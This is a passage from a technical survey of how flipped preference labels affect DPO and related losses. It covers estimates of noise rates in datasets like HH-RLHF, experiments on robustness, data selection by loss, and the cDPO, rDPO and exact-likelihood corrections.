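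*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that in 39% of MultiPref's pairs, annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. The share was 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. The original public release of HelpSteer2 contains less of this disagreement because it left out the pairs where disagreement was high.

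These shares also overstate the rate of wrong labels. With four labelers, a single dissenter makes a pair count as a disagreement. If every pair had a clear winner and each labeler slipped independently 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would show a dissent. But random slips don't explain the disagreements well, because on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators rated one answer significantly better while others rated the other one significantly better.

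Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divergent pairs and assigned each one or more causes. Length was the most common, at 38% of MultiPref's divergent pairs and 44% of HelpSteer2's. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or judged less serious, were a cause in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error.

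That conclusion is plausible for the strong disagreements, but it rests on the researchers' reading of the pairs. They could see that two answers differed in length, but not whether the person who chose the shorter one would choose it again. The retest results suggest that many people would not when their preference was slight.

When each person labels a pair only once, the data can't distinguish flipped labels from real disagreement, however many people label it. In the earlier example, 90% of careful labelers preferred answer A, 20% of labels were flipped, and A won 74% of the time. The same data would arise if everyone preferred A and 26% of labels were flipped, or if 74% preferred A and no labels were flipped. Any estimate of ε therefore needs an additional assumption.

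DPO has the same balance margin in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them either. The reduced margin accurately reflects a divided public if nobody makes mistakes, but it is an error caused by wrong labels if everyone prefers A. Reward models make the cases even harder to tell apart. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave its favored answer a 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed, and a 66% chance when most annotators had called the pair a tie.

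### Flips on top of flips

To measure the harm, researchers usually flip some labels at random and compare the results with a run on the original data. If the original data already contain flips, the rates do not simply add up, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. With an existing rate ε₀ and an independent injected rate ε₁, the total is

ε = ε₀(1 − ε₁) + (1 − ε₀)ε₁.

For 25% existing and 20% injected flips, this gives 0.20 + 0.15, or 35%. The formula is easier to use in the equivalent form 1 − 2ε = (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2ε₁). Here 1 − 2ε is the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones, and each layer of noise multiplies this difference by its own factor.

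| Existing flips | None injected | 20% injected | 30% injected | 40% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| 25% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 45% |

If 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are flipped, an experiment that reports results for "0% to 40% noise" on it actually covers 25% to 45%. It has no results for noise below 25%, and its supposedly clean baseline has already lost half of its net signal.

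Recent experiments still flip labels in datasets that already contain errors. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flipped 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. As the rate rose, DPO's win rate under a GPT judge fell from 59.3% to 56.8% and then 53.4%, and the share of its answers that a separate safety model accepted fell from 45% to 38%. If 25% of the original labels were already wrong, as estimated, then 35%, 40% and 45% of the labels were wrong after flipping, so all three runs used badly corrupted data.

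The formula assumes that the existing flips are unrelated to the content. When they follow a pattern, injected flips can weaken that pattern. In the earlier example, labelers wrongly choose the longer answer on 70% of some pairs. Flipping 20% of all labels at random lowers that rate to 62%, which shrinks the wrong margin but does not correct it.

### The first measurements of damage

To get a baseline without wrong labels, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as correct. A smaller language model, T5-Large with 770 million parameters, generated eight answers per prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They labeled the pairs with the reward model, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained the small model on the result using DPO with β = 0.5. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the reward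 model scored the trained model's answer above the answer from the model before DPO.

On both tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests for help, the win rate fell faster as more labels were flipped. Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% flips, where the win rate stayed above 50%, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

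Later papers often cite the steepest part of this curve as if it were typical. Liang and colleagues, for instance, write that a 10% increase in the noise rate may reduce DPO's win rate by 30%, but don't mention that this happens only when more than 40% of labels are already wrong. The curve steepens there because the net signal, 1 − 2ε, is close to zero. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% reduces the signal by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 50% eliminates the remaining 0.2.

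Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: uniform random flips, flips concentrated on pairs with similar scores, and flips caused by random errors in the scores. All three did similar harm at the same overall rate. Zhu and colleagues found the same for DPO at a 40% rate, with win rates of 53.4% for uniform flips and 53.5% for flips concentrated on close pairs. These results do not extend to systematic bias strong enough to reverse the ranking on some type of pair, because the better answer was still more likely to win in every test.

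### Flip rates close to one half

Im and Li provide the fullest account of when preference optimization tolerates flips, with a theorem, a simulation and experiments on Llama models. In the theorem's two-cluster setting, described earlier, each cluster is a cloud of points on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. A number γ measures how tightly the points gather around the cluster's center, and N is the number of training pairs. If the centers are far enough apart, the guarantee holds for flip rates up to

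ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

where C is a constant. The error on clean pairs is then at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation, 4,096 for a Llama model of this type. The flip rate does not appear in this second expression. Below the threshold, additional flips do not raise the bound on the error at all.

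One lemma in the proof uses C = 3/2, which gives a sense of scale. With that value and γ = 1, the guarantee covers flip rates up to 13% for 1,000 pairs, 36% for 10,000 and 45% for 100,000. With looser clusters, at γ = 1/4, the limit is 9% for 10,000 pairs and 36% for 100,000. These are guarantees, so actual training may tolerate more.

Above the threshold, the theorem describes the error curve only near its end at ε = 1/2. The expected error there is 50%, and the curve has an inflection point, so the error approaches 50% along a nearly straight line. Accuracy should therefore stay flat over a long range of ε and then fall steeply when the data are well separated, and decline more steadily when they are poorly separated.

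Im and Li found this pattern in a simulation. They trained a linear model on artificial points in 512 dimensions, using five levels of γ between 1/8 and 2 and training sets of different sizes, and repeated each setting 100 times. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates when the clusters were tighter or the training sets were larger.

For the experiments on language models, they avoided HH-RLHF because of its existing noise and used Anthropic's collections of model-written statements that express an attitude or its opposite. They chose two behaviors, "desire to remove safety precautions" and "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate with each other). In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of positive and negative statements were 5.1 units apart for the first behavior and 18.3 for the second. The researchers trained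 all of the model's parameters for two epochs (passes through the data) with β = 0.1 and flip rates from 0% to 50%, and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs.

Accuracy on the well-separated behavior held up to a higher flip rate before it fell, while on the other it soon began a roughly linear decline. All three losses followed this pattern, as did flips concentrated on uncertain pairs. Separation depends on the model as well as the data:

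| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The instruction-tuned model was the most robust on both behaviors, and the smallest model was the least robust. Past a certain point, more separation made little difference. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and, if it is low, using a loss designed for noisy labels.

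The experiments match the theorem in the shape of the curves. Im and Li verify that the representations are tightly clustered, but the theorem also requires the two centers to point in sufficiently different directions. The representations have an average length of about 140 units. If the separations between centers refer to the same vectors, the centers differ by about two degrees for the safety behavior and about eight for acausal trades. Robustness at such small angles suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

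The task is a larger limitation. The trained answers were at most six tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and success meant ranking two of them correctly. Thousands of pairs can therefore teach the same distinction, whether a statement expresses the attitude, and the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. The labels in a dataset of open-ended requests don't all teach a single distinction.

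### Why other experiments find more damage

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's accuracy drops sharply as flips increase and calls the method inherently fragile. In Luo and colleagues' test, DPO's win rate against a model trained on clean labels was 34.5% when 30% of comparisons were flipped. Neither result refutes Im and Li, because the experiments differ in several ways that should matter, according to Im and Li's theorem and the weight calculations.

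The harm from flipped labels depends on both separability and dataset size. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule given earlier, going from no flips to 30% multiplies the number of pairs needed by about six, so a dataset can tolerate that rate only if it has far more pairs than the task would otherwise require. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, the chance of a flip also depends on the pair, so flips can be much more frequent on some pairs than on average.

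Longer training can also make wrong labels more harmful. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts. With no injected flips, a second epoch raised Llama's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With flips injected into 20% of the comparisons, Llama's win rate fell from 42.4% after the first epoch to 39.2% after the third, and Mistral's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Memorization would produce this decline, but Im and Li's theorem covers only the training before that phase.

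The training time that the theorem covers is proportional to 1/β², so it is 25 times shorter at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1, other things being equal. Gao and colleagues found that raising β did not protect against flipped labels and sometimes made the results worse. Liang and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarization and 0.1 for dialogue, and flips did more damage in summarization. They attribute the difference to summarization being a more objective task, but the higher β could also have contributed.

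The measured harm also depends on the metric. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a policy at the balance margin for 10% flips (2.2) scores the same as one at the balance margin for 30% flips (0.85). At β = 0.1, however, training has shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 22 in the first policy and by 8.5 in the second. A judge who reads the second policy's answers may notice that it has changed much less from its starting point.

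Win rates also understate harm when a model is far ahead, because a drop in quality then changes its win rate only slightly. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's dialogue answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and its summaries with the ones that people had preferred in the dataset. The last column below shows the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) at 40% injected flips as a fraction of the odds with none.

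| Training data | Model | None injected | 20% | 40% | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (dialogue) | Mistral-7B | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 0.49 |
| UltraFeedback (dialogue) | Llama-2-7B | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 0.77 |
| Alpaca Comparison (dialogue) | Mistral-7B | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 0.83 |
| Alpaca Comparison (dialogue) | Llama-2-7B | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% | 0.78 |
| Reddit summaries | Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 0.58 |
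| Reddit summaries | Llama-2-7B | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 0.41 |

Mistral trained on UltraFeedback with flipped labels wins 83% of the time, about eight points below the 90.6% baseline. Its odds of winning fall by half, from nearly ten to one to less than five to one, so it seems less robust than the win rate alone would suggest. On summaries, the same model loses 13 points, but its odds fall by less. Part of the UltraFeedback drop may reflect differences in training rather than the flips, because the baseline is Zephyr-7B-β, a published model that Liang and colleagues did not train.

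## Are the pairs a model misranks worth learning from?

Many remedies for wrong labels reduce the influence of pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label. A developer who uses one assumes that the label is usually wrong in these cases. When the model is wrong instead, the remedy gives less weight to pairs that could correct it.

### The odds that the label is wrong

Suppose the model ranks a share a of pairs correctly, a share ε of labels are flips, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. A pair is misranked if the model is right and the label flipped, which has probability εa, or if the model is wrong and the label correct, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − a). The share of misranked pairs with a wrong label is therefore

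εa / [εa + (1 − ε)(1 − a)].

| Model's true accuracy | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% | 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 50% | 69% | 79% |

Half of the misranked pairs are mislabeled when a = 1 − ε, that is, when the model judges pairs as accurately as the labelers do. If the model is less accurate than the labelers, most misranked pairs have correct labels. The share can also differ by topic within one dataset, since a model may be more reliable than its labelers on cooking but less reliable on calculus.

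### What a correct label can teach

When the label is right, a pair the policy misranks can be more useful for training than one it already ranks correctly. For example, if a policy has drifted toward curt answers, pairs in which the longer answer wins can help correct the drift, while more pairs won by curt answers would only strengthen it.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) turns this argument into a selection rule. The method computes each pair's DPO margin with an already trained policy, sorts the pairs by margin in ascending order, and keeps those below a threshold. The stated reason is that pairs with small margins are boundary cases, where the model is uncertain. But if the margins are signed rather than absolute, the most strongly misranked pairs come first, and those are also the most likely to have been flipped.

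A model may learn little of value from a pair it misranks, even if the label is correct. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with a logistic loss and no reference policy. In one pair, the winner's reward is only 0.01 higher, but the model strongly favors the loser, so the pair has a weight of 0.92. In another, the winner's reward is 10 higher and the model is undecided, so the weight is 0.50. The first pair therefore influences the model almost twice as much as the second, even though its rewards are nearly tied.

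### What the DPO ablation compared

Rafailov and colleagues defend DPO's weighting with an ablation that removes it. The unweighted version, unlikelihood training, raises the log-probability of the labeled winner and lowers that of the loser. Their evidence that this version degenerates is two sample summaries of Reddit posts, both made up largely of the word "when" repeated. They give no score measuring the degeneration. They left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its answers were generally meaningless, but kept it for a simpler task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone.

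Dropping σ(−z) from the DPO gradient gives the same update as the "unhinged" loss. This has two effects: misranked pairs lose their extra weight, and correctly ranked pairs keep full weight however large their margins become, so training keeps lowering the probabilities of rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues blame "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*", which is the second effect. The ablation therefore supports reducing the weight at large positive margins but gives little evidence for increasing it at negative ones.

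Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *FocalPO*. They multiplied the DPO loss by p^γ, where p = σ(z), which reduces the weight on misranked pairs and still lets the weight approach zero at large positive margins. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. With γ = 0.05, the length-adjusted win rate was 54.7% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 48.2% for DPO, and 22.5% for Mistral-7B, compared with 20.6%. When they instead emphasized misranked pairs by multiplying the loss by (1 − p)^γ, with γ = 1, the model did worse than with DPO.

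Training can evidently do without the full extra weight. But the two changes were far from equal in size, as the gradient weights show:

| Loss | Weight at z = −2 | Weight at z = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 6 |
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Emphasis on misranked pairs, γ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 36 |

FocalPO still weights the misranked pair six times as heavily as the correctly ranked one. The version that did worse mainly downweights pairs the policy already ranks correctly, so its failure may mean those pairs are worth more than is usually argued. The experiment included no injected flips, so it also can't show whether FocalPO gained by discounting wrong labels or by discounting hard pairs.

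### Rankings that DPO leaves uncorrected

Extra weight on a misranked pair is useful only if it changes the ranking. The main evidence that it may not comes from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Angelica Chen, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. They counted a ranking as correct if the policy gave the labeled winner at least as high a probability as the loser. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model misranked when validation loss was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting had begun.

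A short theorem explains why. Let c be the log of the ratio of the loser's probability to the winner's under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the margin reaches βc, so the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.69 to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, a pair with c = 20 needs a loss below 0.13, and one with c = 50 needs a loss below 0.007. Gaps this large can arise from length alone, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

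However, DPO weights a pair by its margin, so a pair that the reference ranks wrongly by probability doesn't necessarily count as misranked. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, all pairs start with the same weight, so DPO initially ignores how the reference ranks the answers. The weight of a wrongly ranked pair can then fade before the model ranks the answers correctly, which *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls "premature satisfaction". When the pair with c = 50 reaches a margin of 2, its weight is down to 0.12, although the loser is still about ten trillion times as probable as the winner.

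Before training, DPO's implicit reward is zero for every answer, so it doesn't rank any answer above another. Liu, Yu and colleagues miss the distinction between ranking by implicit reward and ranking by probability when they write that DPO often fails to correct wrong rankings "made by the implicit reward model prior to training". Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom reverses a ranking by probability, but that doesn't show that the extra weight on pairs with negative margins is wasted.

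HyPO, the method proposed in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, treats these pairs as worth learning from. Where the reference favors the labeled loser, HyPO ignores the reference and uses only the policy's probabilities. The pair with c = 50 starts with a weight of 0.99 instead of the 0.50 it has under DPO, and the weight stays above one half until the policy ranks the winner higher. If the label is wrong, HyPO pushes toward the worse answer almost twice as hard as DPO from the first step.

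Some of the rankings that DPO didn't change may not have needed correcting. Chen and colleagues treat the recorded labels as correct, but perhaps a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong. They also found that better rankings don't always produce better answers. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference, but the win rate later fell while accuracy kept rising. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, so the finding rests on one dataset, though the theorem gives reason to expect similar results on others.

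### Do networks learn the correct labels first?

The case for distrusting misranked pairs comes from research on classification with noisy labels. Networks often fit correct labels before they memorize wrong ones, as Liu, Razavian and colleagues found with an image classifier. Correct labels share patterns, so their gradients reinforce one another, while the gradients from random wrong labels largely cancel out. Before the network memorizes the wrong labels, an example with a high loss is more likely than average to be mislabeled.

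Researchers exploit this with small-loss selection, which trains the network only on the lowest-loss examples in each batch. A network that selects its own examples can reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching reduces that risk by training two networks, each on the low-loss examples selected by the other. The networks start from different random weights, so they make partly different errors. Both techniques need an estimate of the flip rate to set how many examples to drop.

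In DPO, the loss falls as the margin rises, so small-loss selection drops the pairs with the lowest margins. It can't begin immediately, because all pairs start with the same loss.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report an exception to the usual order of learning. They trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 113, in which sums wrap around after 112, and replaced a share of the answers with random wrong ones. They used full-batch training, where each update uses the whole training set. With every optimizer tested, the networks fitted the wrong answers sooner than the correct ones, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong. Liu and Lu explain that the gradients of correct and wrong examples partly conflicted, but each update reduced the loss per example more on the wrong ones.

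These networks reach 100% training accuracy long before they can solve new sums, so at first they memorize the correct answers too. This helps explain the result, because correct labels lose their usual advantage when the network doesn't learn their shared rule early.

Liu and Lu suggest that the effect extends further, because they saw a similar order on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 5% of labels corrupted, a network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one pass through the data. After the second pass, the figures were 6.5% and 46.3%. Each pass in full-batch training is a single update, so the network matched a larger share of wrong labels than correct ones for only one step.

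Even that step probably involved no memorization. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, as the wrong answers were in the arithmetic task, a network that misclassifies 97.1% of images will match 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance, which is almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives 10.8% for the run with 20% corrupted labels, where Liu and Lu measured 10.75%. This objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic result, because a random guess among 113 answers is right less than 1% of the time and the networks eventually fit all the wrong answers.

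Little of this is likely to carry over to ordinary preference training, for three reasons:

- Developers usually train on batches of about 64 to 128 pairs, for one or a few epochs. Liu and Lu expect small batches to weaken or remove the effect, because an update that helps one batch's wrong labels rarely helps the next batch's, though they did not measure this.
- A preference label has only two possible values, so a flip directly opposes whatever the correct labels have in common. An update that teaches the shared pattern raises the loss on the flipped pairs.
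- A language model starts with representations that already separate many good answers from bad ones, so it can learn shared patterns quickly.

The arithmetic experiment is still a reason for caution with pairs that share no easily learned pattern, such as questions that each depend on a different obscure fact. A correct label on such a pair may have as high a loss as a wrong one.

### Training without the hardest pairs

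Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested whether high-loss pairs help. They first checked that difficulty is stable by recording when each of 300 test pairs reached a fixed margin in 40 DPO runs. Models from different families learned the pairs in similar orders. To score a training set, they split it in half, trained a model on each half, and computed each pair's DPO loss with the model that had not seen it, so that memorizing a flipped pair could not lower its loss. They did this three times and averaged the losses.

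They then trained on only the pairs with the lowest losses: the easiest 60% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small, carefully selected dataset, and the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback. For all four models and both datasets, this worked better than training on everything. Whether the easy pairs came in order of difficulty or shuffled made little difference. The largest benchmark gains came on UltraFeedback:

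| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 27.1% | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 24.9% | 24.1% | 48.8% |

The first two columns are win rates against GPT-4 models, and GSM8K tests school math. The gains in chat quality may be overstated, because Gao, Li and colleagues took their DPO win rates from an earlier paper. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO and reached 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2, which would cut the gain from 12 points to 6.5. Gao, Li and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2's prompts to choose the 50% cutoff. But their method improved Arena-Hard scores as well, and it beat DPO in their own runs with matching settings, so the benefit seems real.

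The fall in math scores shows that the discarded pairs were useful. Mistral's score dropped by more than half, partly because the hard pairs included much of the math data and partly because the model stopped writing its answers in the required format. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs brought the score back to 28.6%.

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are mostly correct but beyond the model's ability. They tested this directly by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not prevent the drop in performance. That rules out only the possibility that most of these labels are wrong. If 10% of all labels were flipped and all of them fell in the hardest 40%, a quarter of that group would be wrong, and reversing the whole group would make three quarters of it wrong.

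Their experiment with model size is better evidence. The best share of the Argilla data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Both models used the same labels, so at least some of the pairs that hurt the small model must have been usable. But 19% of the pairs still did more harm than good to the largest model, and many of those could be mislabeled.

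The researchers' examples suggest that both explanations hold, at different levels of difficulty. Near the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance began to decline, the three pairs they print are correctly labeled but hard. One asks for the sum of an 8-digit and a 15-digit number, and another asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Of the three pairs with the highest losses, they judge two to be mislabeled. One prompt asks only for punctuation, but the response labeled as better adds a long description of the scenery, while the other just punctuates the phrase.

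### What a high loss reveals

A high held-out loss shows that the label contradicts what the model learned from the other pairs. The label may be a mistake, the labeler may have unusual taste, or the model may not be capable enough to detect what makes the winner better. One recorded label isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

Very high losses are better evidence of a wrong label than moderate ones. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the labels that Wang and colleagues' ten reward models contradicted most strongly, but it agreed with about half of those where the models' average score difference was near zero. A cutoff that removes 40% or 50% of a dataset therefore removes many pairs outside that extreme group. Methods built to find flips also alter many correct labels. In Luo and colleagues' tests, between 26% and 51% of their own method's correction fell on actual flips, compared with 10%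 to 30% for PLC-DPO.

A low loss doesn't prove that a label is right, either. The model may have memorized a flipped label during training, or it may share the labelers' bias, which can give mislabeled pairs a low loss even on held-out data. Suppose the model and the labelers both favor longer answers, as in the earlier example. Among pairs where the shorter answer is better, only the correctly labeled ones will have a high loss, so discarding high-loss pairs would remove the only evidence against the bias.

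## Can the loss be corrected when the flip rate is known?

The loss can be corrected without identifying the wrong labels, which is useful because a high loss can't prove that a particular label is wrong. Three corrections in use need only the flip rate ε and assume symmetric noise. Despite this shared assumption, they treat misranked pairs very differently.

### Three losses from one assumption

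Write L(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss on a pair with margin z. If the label had named the other answer, the loss would be L(−z). Label smoothing mixes the two:

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z).

Eric Mitchell, who coauthored the DPO paper, proposed this loss, called conservative DPO (cDPO), in a 2023 note. The idea comes from classification, where training toward targets such as 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0 discourages overconfidence. Chowdhury and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues trained reward models for RLHF with the same loss.

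Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury and colleagues took this form from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which shows how to build an unbiased estimate of any loss in binary classification when labels flip at random.

The third correction changes the predicted probability and leaves the logarithm alone. A recorded label can name an answer because the labeler preferred it and no flip occurred, or because the labeler preferred the other answer and a flip did occur. Adding the two probabilities gives the exact likelihood loss:

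−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

In 1988 the statistician Copas proposed a model of this kind for yes-or-no data in which a few responses were recorded wrongly. Patrini and colleagues applied both ideas to neural networks in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2017). They called the change to the loss backward correction and the change to the predictions forward correction. In their terms, rDPO is a backward correction and the exact likelihood is a forward correction.

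Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on the exact likelihood loss, using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The bound is tight at z = 0 but very loose for misranked pairs. With ε = 0.2, the exact loss never exceeds 1.61, but the cDPO loss grows without limit as the model contradicts the label more strongly.

### How hard each loss pushes

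The logistic loss has a convenient property: L(−z) − L(z) = z. Substituting it into the first two formulas gives

- cDPO: L(z) + εz
- rDPO: L(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε).

Both are the DPO loss plus a straight line, and the lines slope in opposite directions. The gradient weight is minus the derivative with respect to z, so cDPO has the weight σ(−z) − ε and rDPO has σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε). For the exact likelihood, the chain rule gives

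(1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

With a flip rate of 20%, the weights are:

| Recorded margin z | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Robust DPO (rDPO) pushes harder on a mislabeled pair than DPO does. In the egg example, the flipped label had a margin of −2, so rDPO would push the policy toward the three-minute egg 1.4 times as hard as DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction when a label is flipped. rDPO compensates by giving correctly labeled pairs more weight, which at a margin of 2 rises from 0.12 to 0.45. A flipped label then has less than three times the weight of a correct one, compared with more than seven times under DPO.

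Only the exact likelihood gives a strongly misranked pair less weight than an undecided one. Its weight can also be written as

pσ(−z) − (1 − p)σ(z),

where p is the probability, according to the current policy, that the label is correct. At z = −2 and ε = 0.2, p is 0.35. The loss in effect trains on both readings of the pair at once, with 35% of the credit going to the label as recorded and 65% to its reverse. As the contradiction grows, p falls, and by z = −4 the weight is down to 0.05. The largest weight, 0.33, comes at z = −0.69, so this loss is redescending.

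At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the corrections differ from DPO only in scale. cDPO and the exact likelihood multiply DPO's weights by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO divides them by 1 − 2ε. Common optimizers largely cancel this difference because they adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients. The corrections matter once the policy has learned enough to rank some pairs opposite to their labels.

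### Label smoothing adds flips

The cDPO loss equals the average DPO loss after randomly reversing a share ε of the labels. Label smoothing therefore acts like a second layer of noise on top of the flips already in the data. By the formula for combining layers, 20% flips and 20% smoothing amount to 32% flips. For a large group of similar pairs on which all careful labelers agree, this lowers the balance margin from 1.39 under DPO to 0.75 under cDPO.

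This makes cDPO an odd remedy for flips that have weakened a preference, since it weakens the preference further. But it does prevent a memorized flip's margin from growing without limit, as it would under DPO. With ε = 0.2, cDPO's weight reaches zero at a recorded margin of 1.39 and then turns negative, so the margin stops growing there, much as it does under IPO.

### Why rDPO is right on average

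Take a pair whose true ranking has margin z, and let c = ε/(1 − 2ε). With probability 1 − ε, the label is correct and the pair pushes toward the better answer with weight σ(−z) + c. With probability ε, the label is flipped and the pair pushes the other way with weight σ(z) + c. The expected push is

(1 − ε)[σ(−z) + c] − ε[σ(z) + c] = σ(−z) − ε + (1 − 2ε)c = σ(−z).

This is DPO's weight on a correct label. Under plain DPO, flips subtract ε from this weight at every margin, and the constant c adds exactly ε back. The result holds for both neural and log-linear policies, because a flip changes only the sign and weight of a pair's gradient.

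The correction also prevents the failure on Long and Servedio's four-example dataset. With unlimited data and the right ε, minimizing the rDPO loss is the same as minimizing the logistic loss on clean labels, which classifies all four examples correctly. The rDPO loss is still convex in the margin, but the theorem does not apply to it because it does not approach zero for large margins. The theorem still applies to cDPO because, on average, cDPO is ordinary DPO with more flips.

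The drawback of rDPO is higher gradient variance. Flipping one label shifts the pair's gradient 1/(1 − 2ε) times as far under rDPO as under DPO, which is 1.7 times as far at a 20% flip rate and five times at 40%. Under cDPO, the shift is 1 − 2ε times as large as under DPO. Only a large number of correct pairs can average out the extra damage each flip does under rDPO.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the variance of their loss as bounded, but they calculate it before dividing by 1 − 2ε and assume limits on the policy's outputs. For flip rate ε and margin z, the variance before the division is ε(1 − ε)z², and the standard deviation after it is √(ε(1 − ε)) · |z| / (1 − 2ε). At margin 4 with 40% flips, this standard deviation is 9.8, while the pair's clean loss is 0.02.

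They also object that the exact likelihood is biased, because its expected value on noisy labels differs from the DPO loss on clean ones. This is true but does not matter much, since training depends on where a loss has its minimum. If the assumed ε is right, the expected losses of both the exact likelihood and rDPO are lowest when the policy assigns the probabilities that careful labelers would produce. The objection does hold for cDPO, whose expected loss is lowest at different probabilities.

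### A loss without a floor

The expected rDPO loss can't fall below zero, but the loss on an actual dataset can. As a recorded margin z grows, L(z) approaches zero while −cz decreases without limit. If each pair has one label and the policy is flexible enough to keep raising every recorded margin, the average loss has no lower bound. The DPO loss also keeps decreasing as margins grow, but its gradient with respect to the margin shrinks toward zero. The rDPO gradient never drops below c in magnitude, which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4.

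Repeated labels don't fully solve the problem. Imagine 100 rewordings of the egg question, with an assumed flip rate of 20% that is exactly right for the dataset as a whole. Chance determines how many of these 100 labels are flipped:

- If 22 are flipped, rDPO settles at a margin of 3.4 and DPO at 1.3.
- If 18 are flipped, rDPO never settles, while DPO stops at 1.5.

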